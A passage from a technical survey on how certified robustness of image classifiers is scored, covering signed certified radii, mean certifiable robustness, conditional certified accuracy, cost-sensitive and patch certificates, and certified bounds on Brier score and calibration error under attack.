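Certified predictions are correct more often than uncertified ones. In the ImageNet experiment from the first section, the classifier correctly labeled 87% of the images certified at radius 0.5 and 27% of the rest. Kalita and Singh found a similar pattern with a weaker guarantee, which covers only their six changes and limits only the average failure rate. They certify an image if its margin exceeds a threshold set on other images. At a permitted failure rate of 5%, 98.9% of the certified images were correctly labeled, compared with 82.6% of the rest.

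The same radius can mean different things in different networks. Yan and Weng give these median estimated radii for a ResNet-18, in units of 0.0001:

| Training | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.91 | 1.67 | 0.829 |
| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 0.825 |
| Reversed (easier copies for all images) | 2.49 | 0.45 | 0.825 |

Adversarial training made the radii of correct predictions almost four times as large, but it also increased the radii of errors, so the radius was no better for distinguishing correct predictions from errors. A typical error of the adversarially trained network has a larger radius than a typical correct prediction of the network with reversed training. The scores in the next section treat the radius as confidence, so they can have the same problem when used to compare networks.

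These radii are also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the largest median in the table is less than one brightness step (1/255), so at least half of each network's correct predictions have no valid certificate at that radius. The results for *RAT* may therefore not hold for networks with the much larger radii that certification researchers aim for.

A user needs labelled examples to convert a radius into a probability that the prediction is correct. If a classifier is right on 930 of 1,000 test images with radii between 0.5 and 0.6, 93% is a reasonable estimate of its accuracy on new images in that range, provided they resemble the test images. A change in class frequencies alone can make this estimate wrong. In the experiment with few birds and cats in the training data, average consistency exceeded accuracy by 17.5 percentage points on the balanced test set, but by only 3.1 points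 after Kalita and Singh reweighted the test images to match the training frequencies.

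## How can a score penalise confident errors?

A classifier can give a wrong label to every image in a large region, and none of the scores in earlier sections charges it for doing so. The simplest remedy is to put a minus sign in front of the certified radius whenever the prediction is wrong. A correct prediction with a radius of 0.5 then has a signed certified radius of +0.5, and a wrong one with the same radius has −0.5. The mean over n test inputs is

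(sum of radii of correct predictions − sum of radii of wrong predictions) / n.

In the ten-point example, A scores (3.8 − 0.2)/10 = 0.36 and B scores (7.2 − 3.6)/10 = 0.36. B has the higher average certified radius (ACR), 0.72 against 0.38, but the penalty for its two stable errors lowers its score to the same value as A's.

A fragile error and a stable error both mislabel the original image, but one reason to penalise the stable error more is that it is harder to catch. Any change within the certified radius, such as a little camera noise, leaves the wrong label unchanged. A user who acts only on predictions with large certified radii will accept the stable error and reject the fragile one.

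### Mean certifiable robustness

Béthune, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *The Many Faces of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, study networks that separate two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Such a network has a single output f(x), whose sign is the predicted label. If L = 1, the input must move by at least |f(x)| before the output can reach zero, so |f(x)| is a certified ℓ2 radius. (The √2 in the earlier formula appears only when two class scores can move in opposite directions.) The signed certified radius is y·f(x), where y is the true label, so it is positive for a correct prediction and negative for a wrong one.

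The mean certifiable robustness (MCR) of a class is the mean of y·f(x) over that class. Adding the two classes gives

MCR = (mean of f over class +1) − (mean of f over class −1).

The paper's first version, from 2021, uses −y·f(x) only as a loss for training networks. A later version, retitled *Pay Attention to Your Loss*, defines MCR as a measure of robustness.

The definition has no weights apart from the plus and minus signs, so an error subtracts as much as a correct prediction with the same radius adds. Both classes count equally, whatever their sizes. When the classes are equally large, MCR is twice the mean signed radius.

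The equal weighting helps when classes differ in size. Suppose 90 of 100 medical scans are healthy, and a network classifies every scan as healthy with a radius of 5. Its mean signed radius is (90 × 5 − 10 × 5)/100 = 4, but its MCR is 5 − 5 = 0. Larger radii would raise the mean signed radius without making the network any more useful.

But a drawback of the equal weighting is that we can't use MCR to choose the threshold between the classes. Adding a constant to f raises both class means by the same amount and leaves MCR unchanged. Suppose a network outputs 1 for every image in class +1 and −1 for every image in class −1. It labels everything correctly and has an MCR of 2. If we add 10 to its output, the values become 11 and 9, so half of the labels are wrong, but MCR is still 2.

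### Why the highest-scoring networks can classify poorly

The highest MCR that any 1-Lipschitz function can reach is the Wasserstein distance between the two classes. This is the smallest average distance we would have to move the inputs of one class to make them match those of the other.

Pairing each input in class −1 with one in class +1 shows why MCR can't be higher. A 1-Lipschitz function's outputs for the two inputs in a pair differ by at most the distance between those inputs, so MCR is at most the average distance over all pairs. The pairing with the shortest average distance gives the tightest limit. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality theorem guarantees that some 1-Lipschitz function reaches this limit. Such functions are Wasserstein discriminators, which researchers also use to train image generators.

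Béthune and colleagues describe these functions as optimally robust, but also prove that some are barely better than guessing. Their proof uses points on a line. For example, 20 points of class −1 could lie at 0, 4, 8, …, 76, and 20 points of class +1 at 3, 7, 11, …, 79. The best pairing matches each −1 point with the +1 point 3 units to its right, so the highest possible MCR is 3.

To reach 3, the output must rise by the full 3 within every pair. The next pair begins 1 further along, so the output can fall by at most 1 before it must rise again. It therefore climbs by at least 2 from each pair to the next. Both classes have low outputs near the left end and high outputs near the right end, so no threshold can separate the classes.

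The table gives one such function, with its threshold near the middle, and a classifier that puts a boundary halfway between each pair of neighbouring points.

| Position and true class | Output, highest MCR | Signed radius | Output, halfway boundaries | Signed radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, class −1 | −20.5 | +20.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| 3, class +1 | −17.5 | −17.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 4, class −1 | −18.5 | +18.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
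| 7, class +1 | −15.5 | −15.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| … | | | | |
| 76, class −1 | +17.5 | −17.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 79, class +1 | +20.5 | +20.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| MCR, all 40 points | 3.0 | | 1.1 | |
| Accuracy | 55% | | 100% | |

The function with the highest MCR labels 22 of the 40 points (55%) correctly, and no other function with an MCR of 3 can do better. Béthune and colleagues put the limit at 52.5%, but they overlook the possible fall of 1 between pairs. With more points, the best possible accuracy approaches 50%. The classifier with halfway boundaries labels every point correctly, but its MCR is little more than a third as high.

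This is an artificial worst case. If the classes formed two distant clusters, a function with the highest MCR could separate them perfectly with the right threshold. But the paper also cites experiments in which networks trained on this loss were weak classifiers.

### Rewards that are linear in the margin

This happens because MCR is linear. Raising an output from 17.5 to 20.5 adds as much to the score as raising it from −1.5 to 1.5, though only the second change corrects an error. In the example, the function makes an error of −17.5 at position 3 but more than offsets it with +20.5 at position 0. A function that does this for all 20 pairs scores higher than one that makes no errors.

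Other losses limit what a large margin can earn. The hinge loss, max(0, m − y·f(x)), stops improving once the signed radius reaches a target m. The cross-entropy loss for two classes is log(1 + exp(−τ·y·f(x))), where the scale factor τ is the temperature. Here is how much each measure improves when a signed radius rises by 1 in three different places:

| Measure | From −3 to −2 | From −0.5 to +0.5 | From +2 to +3 |
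|---|---|---|---|
| MCR (linear) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge loss, m = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy, τ = 1 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The hinge and cross-entropy losses penalise confident errors heavily but give little or no reward for enlarging certificates that are already large, so a designer can't make up for many serious errors by raising a few large margins.

The temperature τ determines how closely cross-entropy resembles MCR. If τ is very small, the loss curve is almost straight over the range of outputs a network produces, so minimising the loss is nearly the same as maximising the mean signed radius. Béthune and colleagues trained Lipschitz networks to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with different limits on the Lipschitz constant L. Raising L has the same effect as raising τ. With a low limit, the networks made many errors even on their training images. They attribute this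 to the loss, because any classifier that an unconstrained network can represent has a 1-Lipschitz version with the same decision boundary.

The linear loss is a poor training objective on its own, but it has been used as one term of a training loss. Adding a hinge loss to it keeps some of the reward for large margins, and the weight on the hinge loss sets the balance between accuracy and large certificates.

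We could also avoid trading errors against radii. Béthune and colleagues find that, among the classifiers with the lowest possible error rate, the one with the largest certificates is the function that gives each input its signed distance to the best possible decision boundary. Its certified radii equal its true robust radii. Nobody can build this function for real images, because it requires knowing the best possible classifier, but we can still rank classifiers by the same principle, comparing accuracy first and using radii only to break ties. A and B are both 80% accurate, so ACR would break the tie in B's favour, and B's stable errors would again go unpenalised.

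### Choosing the penalty and the cap

A more general score subtracts the radii of wrong predictions with a weight λ:

score = ACR − λ · (sum of radii of wrong predictions) / n.

Setting λ = 0 gives ACR, and setting λ = 1 gives the mean signed radius. A scores 0.38 − 0.02λ and B scores 0.72 − 0.36λ, so B scores higher when λ < 1 and A scores higher when λ > 1. Their tie at λ = 1 is a coincidence of these numbers.

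An evaluator can also cap the radii, as in the ART score. The table shows both choices:

| Cap on radii | λ = 0: A | λ = 0: B | λ = 1: A | λ = 1: B | λ = 2: A | λ = 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| none | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

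With λ = 1, A leads at caps of 0.5 and 1.0, B leads at 1.5, and they tie without a cap. B does best with a cap of 1.5 because its four large correct certificates still get full credit, while the radii of its two errors are cut from 1.8 to 1.5. With λ = 2 and any of the three caps, the penalty for B's two errors exactly cancels the credit for its four large certificates, so its score of 0.12 comes from its four radii of 0.3.

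The two classifiers stay the same throughout the table. Anyone who publishes a signed score therefore has to state the penalty and the cap, and ideally justify them by the harm errors cause and how far an attacker can perturb an input.

### The constant classifier under signed scores

Signed scores do solve one problem with ACR, which a constant classifier can raise without limit. With a certified radius of R on K equally common classes, the constant classifier has an ACR of R/K, but its mean signed radius is

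R/K − R(K − 1)/K = −R(K − 2)/K.

With ten classes, a constant classifier with radius R has a mean signed radius of −0.8R, so increasing R lowers the score. The constant Lipschitz network from the section on ACR, with a radius of 70.7, has an ACR of 7.07 but a mean signed radius of −56.6.

With two equally common classes and a penalty of λ = 1, the constant classifier scores zero for every radius R. With K equally common classes and a general penalty λ, its score is R(1 − λ(K − 1))/K, which is negative whenever λ is greater than 1/(K − 1). On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the score is negative for any λ above 1/9.

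The protection fails if one class makes up more than half of the test set, as in the medical scan example. An evaluator can restore it by averaging within each class first, as MCR does, or by capping the radii.

A signed score can also favour classifiers that abstain. Abstentions score zero, and a classifier whose radii are about the same for correct and wrong predictions has a positive mean signed radius only if more than half of its predictions are correct. On a difficult task with 1,000 classes, a classifier with 45% accuracy could therefore score below a program that always abstains. Whether that is reasonable depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

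### What a loose certificate does to a signed score

A loose certificate can only lower certified accuracy and ACR, but it can raise a signed score. If a verifier proved radii of 0.9 instead of 1.8 for B's two errors, B's mean signed radius would rise from 0.36 to 0.54 even though B had not changed.

To get a lower bound on the true mean signed radius, an evaluator needs an upper bound on the radius of every error, which attacks can provide. Suppose the smallest label-changing perturbations that attacks find for B's two errors both have size 2.4. The errors' robust radii are then at most 2.4, and B's true mean signed radius is at least (7.2 − 4.8)/10 = 0.24. Certificates alone can't establish this bound, so an evaluation with penalties also has to run attacks on the misclassified inputs, which evaluators normally skip.

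### More than two classes

Changing a wrong prediction always corrects it when there are only two classes, but may produce another wrong prediction when there are more. In that case, there are two reasonable ways to measure how serious an error is.

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives a photograph of a cat a score of 2.0 for "dog", 1.9 for "fox" and 0.5 for "cat". "Dog" leads "fox" by 0.1, so the certified radius is 0.1/√2, or about 0.07. The signed certified radius is −0.07 because the prediction is wrong. The true-class margin is 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5. By the same argument as for the certified radius, the network classifies no image within 1.5/√2, or about 1.06, of this one as a cat.

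A score based on the signed certified radius would treat this error as minor, because a small change to the input might be enough to change the label. A score based on the true-class margin would treat it as serious, because no small change can correct the label. The radius is the better guide to whether a user who relies on certificates would accept the error, since 0.07 is too small to pass most thresholds, while the margin is better for judging how far the network is from being right. This choice does not arise with MCR, but only because MCR covers two classes.

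### Conditional certified accuracy

A user who accepts only predictions certified at radius r mainly wants to know how many of them are wrong. Conditional certified accuracy, the share of correct predictions among the inputs certified at r, measures this without a penalty weight.

At r = 0.5, A certifies four predictions, all correct, so its conditional certified accuracy is 100%. B certifies six, of which four are correct, so its score is 67%. Conditional certified accuracy therefore distinguishes the two classifiers, even though both have a certified accuracy of 40%.

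The score needs another number beside it, because a classifier can reach 100% by certifying almost nothing. Coverage is the share of all inputs certified at r. Certified accuracy is the product of the two:

certified accuracy = coverage × conditional certified accuracy.

| Radius | A: coverage | A: conditional | B: coverage | B: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
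| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 100% | 60% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 100% | 60% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0% | undefined | 60% | 67% |
| 1.6 | 0% | undefined | 20% | 0% |

At r = 0.7, A's perfect score comes from a single prediction. At r = 1.0, A has no score because it certifies nothing. B's conditional accuracy falls as the radius grows, and at r = 1.6 every prediction it certifies is wrong, even though a higher threshold usually selects more reliable predictions.

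Béthune and colleagues study a classifier with such a threshold. It answers +1 if f(x) is at least m, −1 if f(x) is at most −m, and otherwise gives no answer. With L = 1, every answer has a certified radius of at least m, and any two inputs that receive opposite answers lie at least 2m apart. A larger m gives stronger certificates but leaves more inputs unanswered, and the remaining answers can still be wrong.

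Smoothed classifiers with an abstention rule have the same limitation. In an ImageNet experiment that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, 23% of the predictions were wrong but returned with statistical confidence. "Confidence" here means that the returned class is the one that wins the vote over noisy copies, except with a small failure probability α. Drawing more copies makes the winner more certain but doesn't make it the correct class. It can even add confident errors, because some close votes that would have ended in abstention now produce a wrong label.

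### From two shares to a cost

Coverage and conditional certified accuracy lead back to a penalty once someone has to decide whether to use the classifier. Suppose a correct certified prediction is worth 1, a wrong certified prediction costs λ, and an uncertified one goes to a person at no gain or loss. The average value per input is

(share correct and certified) − λ · (share wrong and certified).

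Subtracting the rate of certified errors at a given radius from the certified accuracy at that radius gives a score that penalises confident errors. Averaging this score over radii from zero to the largest certified radius gives the mean signed radius, up to a constant factor, because the mean signed radius is the area under the certified accuracy curve minus the area under the corresponding curve for certified errors.

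At radius 0.5, A's value is 0.4 for any penalty λ, and B's is 0.4 − 0.2λ. If the penalty for an error is more than twice the reward for a correct prediction (λ > 2), B's value is negative, so using B is worse than sending every input to a person.

The smoothed ImageNet classifier from the first section certified 47.6% of the images correctly at radius 0.5 and 7.0% wrongly, so its break-even penalty is 47.6/7.0, or about 6.8. Using it to sort holiday photographs might be worthwhile, since a wrong label does little harm there. If the penalty for an error is ten times the value of a correct label, the classifier's value is 0.476 − 0.70, or about −0.22 per image. The traffic sign classifier from the same section certified about 75% correctly and 1% wrongly, so its break-even penalty is about 75. However, that result is for a much smaller radius and for data where few predictions are wrong.

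These calculations assume that the test images resemble the ones the classifier will process in use. If errors are more common in use than in the test, the break-even penalty is lower.

### Weighing errors by class

The scores so far give the same penalty to every error with the same radius. But mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign is more dangerous than mistaking it for a yield sign. Cost-sensitive certification, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, accounts for such differences with a cost matrix, a table that gives the harm of each wrong label for each true class.

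A certificate can then rule out just the harmful labels instead of every label change. Suppose a smoothed classifier with σ = 1 is given an image of a stop sign, and "stop" gets 60% of the votes, "yield" 30% and "speed limit" 2%. By the two-class formula, and ignoring sampling error, the label can't change within a radius of (0.25 + 0.52)/2, or about 0.39. The dangerous mistake is "speed limit", which must at least get more votes than "stop" to become the output. That can't happen within a radius of (0.25 + 2.05)/2, or about 1.15, so the certified radius against this mistake is about three times the ordinary one.

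Costs of this kind depend on which classes the classifier confuses, not on how confident it is. If the classifier already labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the error has the same high cost whether the wrong label has a radius of 0.1 or 1.8. The signed certified radius penalises the second error 18 times as much as the first, but ignores how dangerous the confusion is. An evaluator could combine the two by multiplying each error's radius by its cost, but would then need a cap as well as a cost for every ordered pair of classes, which means 999,000 costs for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

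### The case against a penalty

A certified error is stable, so subtracting its radius from a robustness score penalises a classifier for the property the score is supposed to measure. The error already lowers clean accuracy, which evaluators can report separately.

Certificates don't use the right answer because nobody knows it when a network is in use. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) takes the same approach for networks that predict a number instead of a class. Its certificate guarantees that the output stays within a set distance of the network's original prediction, which the user can compute, but guarantees nothing about the true value.

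Other certificates take correctness into account, and for some of them a minus sign would be a mistake. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, consider an attacker who can change every pixel inside one small patch anywhere in an image, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. The defence must warn the user about wrong labels but doesn't have to prevent them. Zhou and colleagues distinguish methods that guarantee a warning for every change of label from those that guarantee one for every wrong label.

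The difference matters for images that the network misclassifies before any attack. In one of the paper's examples, a network mistakes a cliff sign for a sign that lifts the speed limit, and the system issues a warning. An attacker then adds a patch that removes the warning without changing the wrong label. A guarantee that covers only label changes doesn't cover this attack.

The HiCert method covers both cases. It masks one region of the image at a time, so that at least one mask hides the patch completely, then runs the network on each masked copy. It warns the user if any copy receives a different label from the full image or is labelled with low confidence. To certify an image during testing, it checks that the network gives each masked copy either the true label or a label with low confidence.

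This is enough to catch every wrong label. The copy whose mask hides the patch is identical for the original and the attacked image. If the classifier gives this copy the true label, that label differs from the wrong one on the full image, and the user gets a warning. If it gives the copy any other label, its confidence is low, which also triggers a warning. On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image, the gap between clean and certified accuracy was 0.1 percentage points for HiCert, compared with 9.1 for the best earlier method.

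HiCert can therefore certify a misclassified image. The certificate guarantees a warning for the original error and for every attacked version that is still misclassified, so subtracting it from the score would penalise a classifier for detecting its own errors. But the number of certificates isn't a sufficient score on its own. As Zhou and colleagues note, a detector that warns about every image would certify all of them and be useless. Here too, an evaluator has to report how many images pass without a warning and how many of those are classified correctly.

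The strongest practical objection to a penalty is that its size is a judgement about how much harm confident errors do. With λ = 1, a wrong prediction with a radius of 1.8 cancels six correct ones with radii of 0.3, and nothing about the classifier or the data shows that this is the right trade-off. A designer can also improve the score by reducing the radii of errors. If B's two errors had radii of 0.1 instead of 1.8, its mean signed radius would rise from 0.36 to 0.70, but B would still mislabel the same two inputs. The change would help users who filter predictions by their certificates, but not those who act on every prediction.

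Setting the penalty λ to zero, as ACR does, treats a certified error as no more harmful than an abstention. This may be true when a person always checks the classifier's output, but it is hard to defend when a system acts on certified predictions automatically. If evaluators publish the share of correct and of wrong predictions certified at each radius, readers can apply their own penalty and cap without running the classifier again.

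Few evaluations provide this, although the two used for the first section's table of outcomes give both shares for at least one radius. The main comparisons in the other work from 2025 and 2026 described so far use certified accuracy or, in some cases, ACR, and none ranks classifiers by a signed radius.

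## Can the quality of confidence scores be certified?

Signed scores treat the certified radius as a measure of confidence, but users usually see a probability, such as "stop sign, 90%". A certificate for the label doesn't protect this probability. An attacker who can't change the label may still lower the 90% to 55%, or raise the confidence of a wrong prediction from 55% to 90%. To limit this damage, we need a measure of how good confidence scores are and a bound on how much worse an attacker can make them.

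### Calibration error

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. To estimate the expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, compares accuracy with mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|,

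where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions with confidence 0.9, of which 48 are correct, and 40 with confidence 0.6, of which 26 are correct. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

Calibration is separate from accuracy. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier with a confidence of 0.5 in every prediction. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 whether it is always right or always wrong.

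Calibration error is hard to estimate even without an attacker. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) compares estimators on four synthetic problems. The usual binned estimate did well on three, but on the fourth its error stayed large however much data it used. An estimator with a guarantee needed about ten million samples to bound the calibration error to within about 0.02.

### The Brier score and honest confidence

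The Brier score combines accuracy and calibration. Emde and colleagues use the top-label version, which is the mean of (c − z)² over the test set. Here z is the confidence in the predicted label, and c is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct prediction has a squared error of 0.01 and a wrong one has a squared error of 0.81.

The squared penalty is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a label has probability p of being correct and the forecaster reports q. The expected penalty is

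p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when q = p. For p = 0.6, *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) calculates that an honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.24.

Suppose the forecaster instead gains q when the label is correct and loses q when it is wrong. The expected reward is (2p − 1)q, which rises with q whenever p is above 0.5, so the best report for any such p is 1.

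| Reported confidence (p = 0.6) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared penalty (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Expected linear reward (higher is better) | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The squared penalty discourages overstated confidence because each further increase in confidence reduces the penalty by less if the label is correct and raises it by more if the label is wrong. With the linear reward, each increase adds or subtracts the same amount, so the best confidence to report depends only on whether the label is more likely to be correct or wrong. Mean certifiable robustness (MCR) is also linear, with the margin in place of q.

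*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes the zero–one loss, which counts errors and so measures accuracy, as proper but not strictly proper. Honest reporting is never worse than the alternatives, but a forecaster gets the same loss by reporting 0.99 instead of 0.6, because both are above 0.5.

### Attacks that change only the confidence

Suppose a lender uses a classifier's confidence to set interest rates. An attacker who distorts the confidence can make risky loans look safe, and a lender who monitors only accuracy won't notice. If the lender also monitors calibration, the attacker can make the calibration look so bad that the lender withdraws the classifier.

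Emde and colleagues tested four such attacks, extending earlier work by Ido Galil and Ran El-Yaniv. Each uses PGD to raise or lower the probability of either the true class or the predicted class, and stops before the label changes. The table gives the calibration error of two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet under attacks limited to an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, calculated using bins with equal numbers of predictions.

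| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| Lower the true class | 47.2% | 11.6% |
| Raise the true class | 1.1% | 7.4% |
| Lower the predicted class | 25.2% | 13.5% |
| Raise the predicted class | 23.7% | 0.9% |

Lowering the true class's probability does the most damage to the ordinary network. It reduces confidence in correct predictions, and on misclassified images it tends to shift probability from the right answer to the wrong one. Adversarial training reduces this damage considerably but doesn't eliminate it. Raising the predicted class's probability improves the adversarially trained network's calibration, which suggests that this network was already underconfident.

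*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, 2024) reports that such attacks need only a few queries to the network and that existing defences remain limited.

### Bounding the confidence of one input

These attacks were on networks without certificates. For smoothed classifiers, Kumar and colleagues limit how far an attack can move the confidence. They average the base classifier's softmax scores over the noisy copies instead of counting votes. If the average is z, a perturbation of ℓ2 size R can only move it to a value between

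l = Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − R/σ) and u = Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) + R/σ).

The argument is the same as for votes. The worst base classifier with an average score of z gives 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other.

Real scores are rarely so extreme, and a tighter version of the bound uses their whole distribution. For each score s, it limits how much an attack can change the share of noisy copies that score at least s, then combines these limits into a bound on the average. Suppose half of the copies score 0.8 and half score 0.6, so that z = 0.7, and R/σ = 0.5. The basic bounds are 0.51 and 0.85. The tighter method uses the fact that every copy scores at least 0.6 and none scores above 0.8. An attack can only change the share that scores 0.8, from 50% to between 31% and 69%, so the average stays between 0.66 and 0.74. (These figures ignore sampling error.)

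Kumar and colleagues note that their method doesn't guarantee calibration. It can guarantee, for example, that an attacker can't push a confidence of 0.7 below 0.66, but not that predictions made with 0.7 confidence are right 70% of the time.

### The certified Brier score

The certified Brier score is the largest top-label Brier score an attacker could cause within radius R, given the bounds l and u. Emde and colleagues compute it only for inputs whose label has a certificate at R. The attacker can't change whether these predictions are correct, only how confident they are. For a correct prediction, the penalty (1 − z)² grows as z falls, so the worst case is z = l. For a wrong prediction, the penalty z² grows with z, so the worst case is z = u. With n certified inputs,

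certified Brier score = (1/n) · [Σ over correct (1 − l)² + Σ over wrong u²].

Here is the calculation for two inputs:

| Prediction | Confidence | l to u | Penalty without attack | Worst penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.97 | 0.01 | (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.8² = 0.64 |
| Mean | | | 0.185 | 0.365 |

No smaller bound is possible if we know only l, u and which predictions are correct. The confidence is allowed to equal l or u, and each penalty depends only on its own input's confidence, so all inputs can reach their worst penalties at once. But if l and u are loose, there may be no perturbation that moves the confidence all the way to l or u, in which case the true worst score is lower.

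We can also score classifiers A and B from the ten-point example. Suppose both are smoothed with σ = 0.5 and their confidence is the winning class's share of the vote. An input with certified radius ρ then has confidence Φ(ρ/σ), and an attack of size R can move that confidence anywhere between Φ((ρ − R)/σ) and Φ((ρ + R)/σ).

| R | A: inputs covered | A: certified Brier score | B: inputs covered | B: certified Brier score |
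|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 0.12 | 10 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.18 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0 | undefined | 6 | 0.35 |

B does worse because its two errors have a confidence of almost 1, so each receives a penalty of almost 1, the maximum. A squared penalty is never negative, so B's four large correct certificates can't offset these penalties as they can in a signed score.

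The comparison also depends on which inputs the score leaves out. At R = 0.25, A's two errors have no certificate, so its score no longer includes them. We can get a valid bound for all ten inputs by assigning each uncovered input the maximum penalty of 1. At R = 0.5, A's bound is then 0.67 and B's is 0.60, so the ranking reverses. A certified Brier score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how many inputs the score covers.

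### Why calibration error is harder to bound

The worst confidences for the Brier score aren't always the worst for calibration error, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin. The two inputs in the table above are an example, if one bin holds confidences below 0.5 and another holds the rest. Both predictions start in the upper bin, where accuracy is 0.5 and mean confidence is 0.75, so the ECE is 0.25. Changing their confidences to the worst values for the Brier score, 0.7 and 0.8, leaves the mean confidence and the ECE unchanged.

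An attacker can do more damage by lowering the wrong prediction's confidence from 0.6 to just under 0.5 and the correct one's from 0.9 to 0.7. Each prediction is then alone in its bin, with gaps of almost 0.5 for the wrong one and 0.3 for the correct one, so the ECE rises to almost 0.40. Yet the wrong prediction's Brier penalty falls from 0.36 to almost 0.25.

The attacker must therefore choose both a bin and a confidence for each input, and the best choice for one input depends on the choices for all the others. With 2,000 inputs and 15 bins, there are up to 15²⁰⁰⁰ assignments. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each input and bin, a variable is 1 if the input is in that bin and 0 if it is not. The constraints require each input to be in exactly one bin and its confidence to lie within both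 that bin and the bounds l and u.

The search for a solution uses ADMM, which repeatedly improves one group of variables while holding the others fixed. It takes less than two minutes for 7,000 inputs and 15 bins. It found calibration errors up to 20 percentage points higher than those found by gradient ascent on a smoothed version of the ECE.

Emde and colleagues call the result an approximate certified calibration error. The search may miss a worse assignment, so the result is not a proven upper bound. It also does not show that an attack of that strength exists, because there may be no perturbation that produces the confidences the search finds.

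But the certified Brier score does give a proven upper bound. In each bin, the gap between accuracy and mean confidence is at most the average of |c − z|. The ECE is therefore at most the average of |c − z| over all inputs, which in turn is at most the square root of the Brier score. So no attack within R can raise the ECE of the covered inputs above

√(certified Brier score).

For the two inputs, this limit is √0.365, or about 0.60. The limit is loose at small radii and can be very tight at large ones. For one smoothed ImageNet network with σ = 1.0, the search found a calibration error of 13.2% at radius 0.05, where the limit is 44.4%, and 80.9% at radius 3, where the limit is 81.4%.

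### Results for smoothed classifiers

Emde and colleagues first evaluated Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 100,000 noisy copies per image and α = 0.001. At radius 0.25, the certified Brier score was about twice the score without an attack for classifiers with little noise, but less than 50% higher for those with more noise. This difference arises because the bounds l and u depend on R/σ. As with certified accuracy, a low σ gives better scores at small radii and a high σ at large ones.

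They then tried to improve these scores with calibration training, which replaces SmoothAdv's adversarial training examples with images altered to increase the calibration error. The table shows the worst calibration error the search found on CIFAR-10. Each figure is the lowest among networks with close to the highest certified accuracy at that radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | SmoothAdv | SmoothAdv, trained longer | Calibration training |
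|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| 0.2 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| 0.5 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 42.7% | 42.2% |
| 1.0 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% |

Calibration training starts from a finished SmoothAdv network, so the fair comparison is with a network that received extra SmoothAdv training. Up to radius 0.5, the extra training alone produces almost all of the improvement. At radius 1.0, it produces about half, and the certified Brier scores in the table's last three columns are 0.36, 0.32 and 0.25.

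Calibration training also helped on three other small-image datasets. On photographs of house numbers, it lowered the worst calibration error found at radius 1.0 from 60.2% to 49.7%. On ImageNet, the error fell only from 66.1% to 65.0%.

Even with the improved figures, the bounds at radius 1.0 allow an attacker to make confidence differ from accuracy by 47 percentage points on average without changing any certified CIFAR-10 label. A real attacker may achieve less if l and u are loose. Emde and colleagues' attacks don't show how much less, because they were run on unsmoothed networks.

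### CalCErt: a bound for each bin

In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) bound the miscalibration of each confidence bin separately, without smoothing or retraining the network. Their work on medical images describes guarantees for calibration under attack as overlooked and doesn't cite Emde and colleagues.

For each image, they compute the gradient of the confidence, which shows how fast the confidence changes as the image changes. The largest gradient length in a bin serves as the bin's Lipschitz constant L. An attack of ℓ2 size R should then move any confidence in the bin by at most L·R. They keep only images whose confidence is at least L·R from the edges of the bin, so that the attack can't move them to another bin. The bound is

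miscalibration under attack ≤ clean miscalibration + sampling error + L·R.

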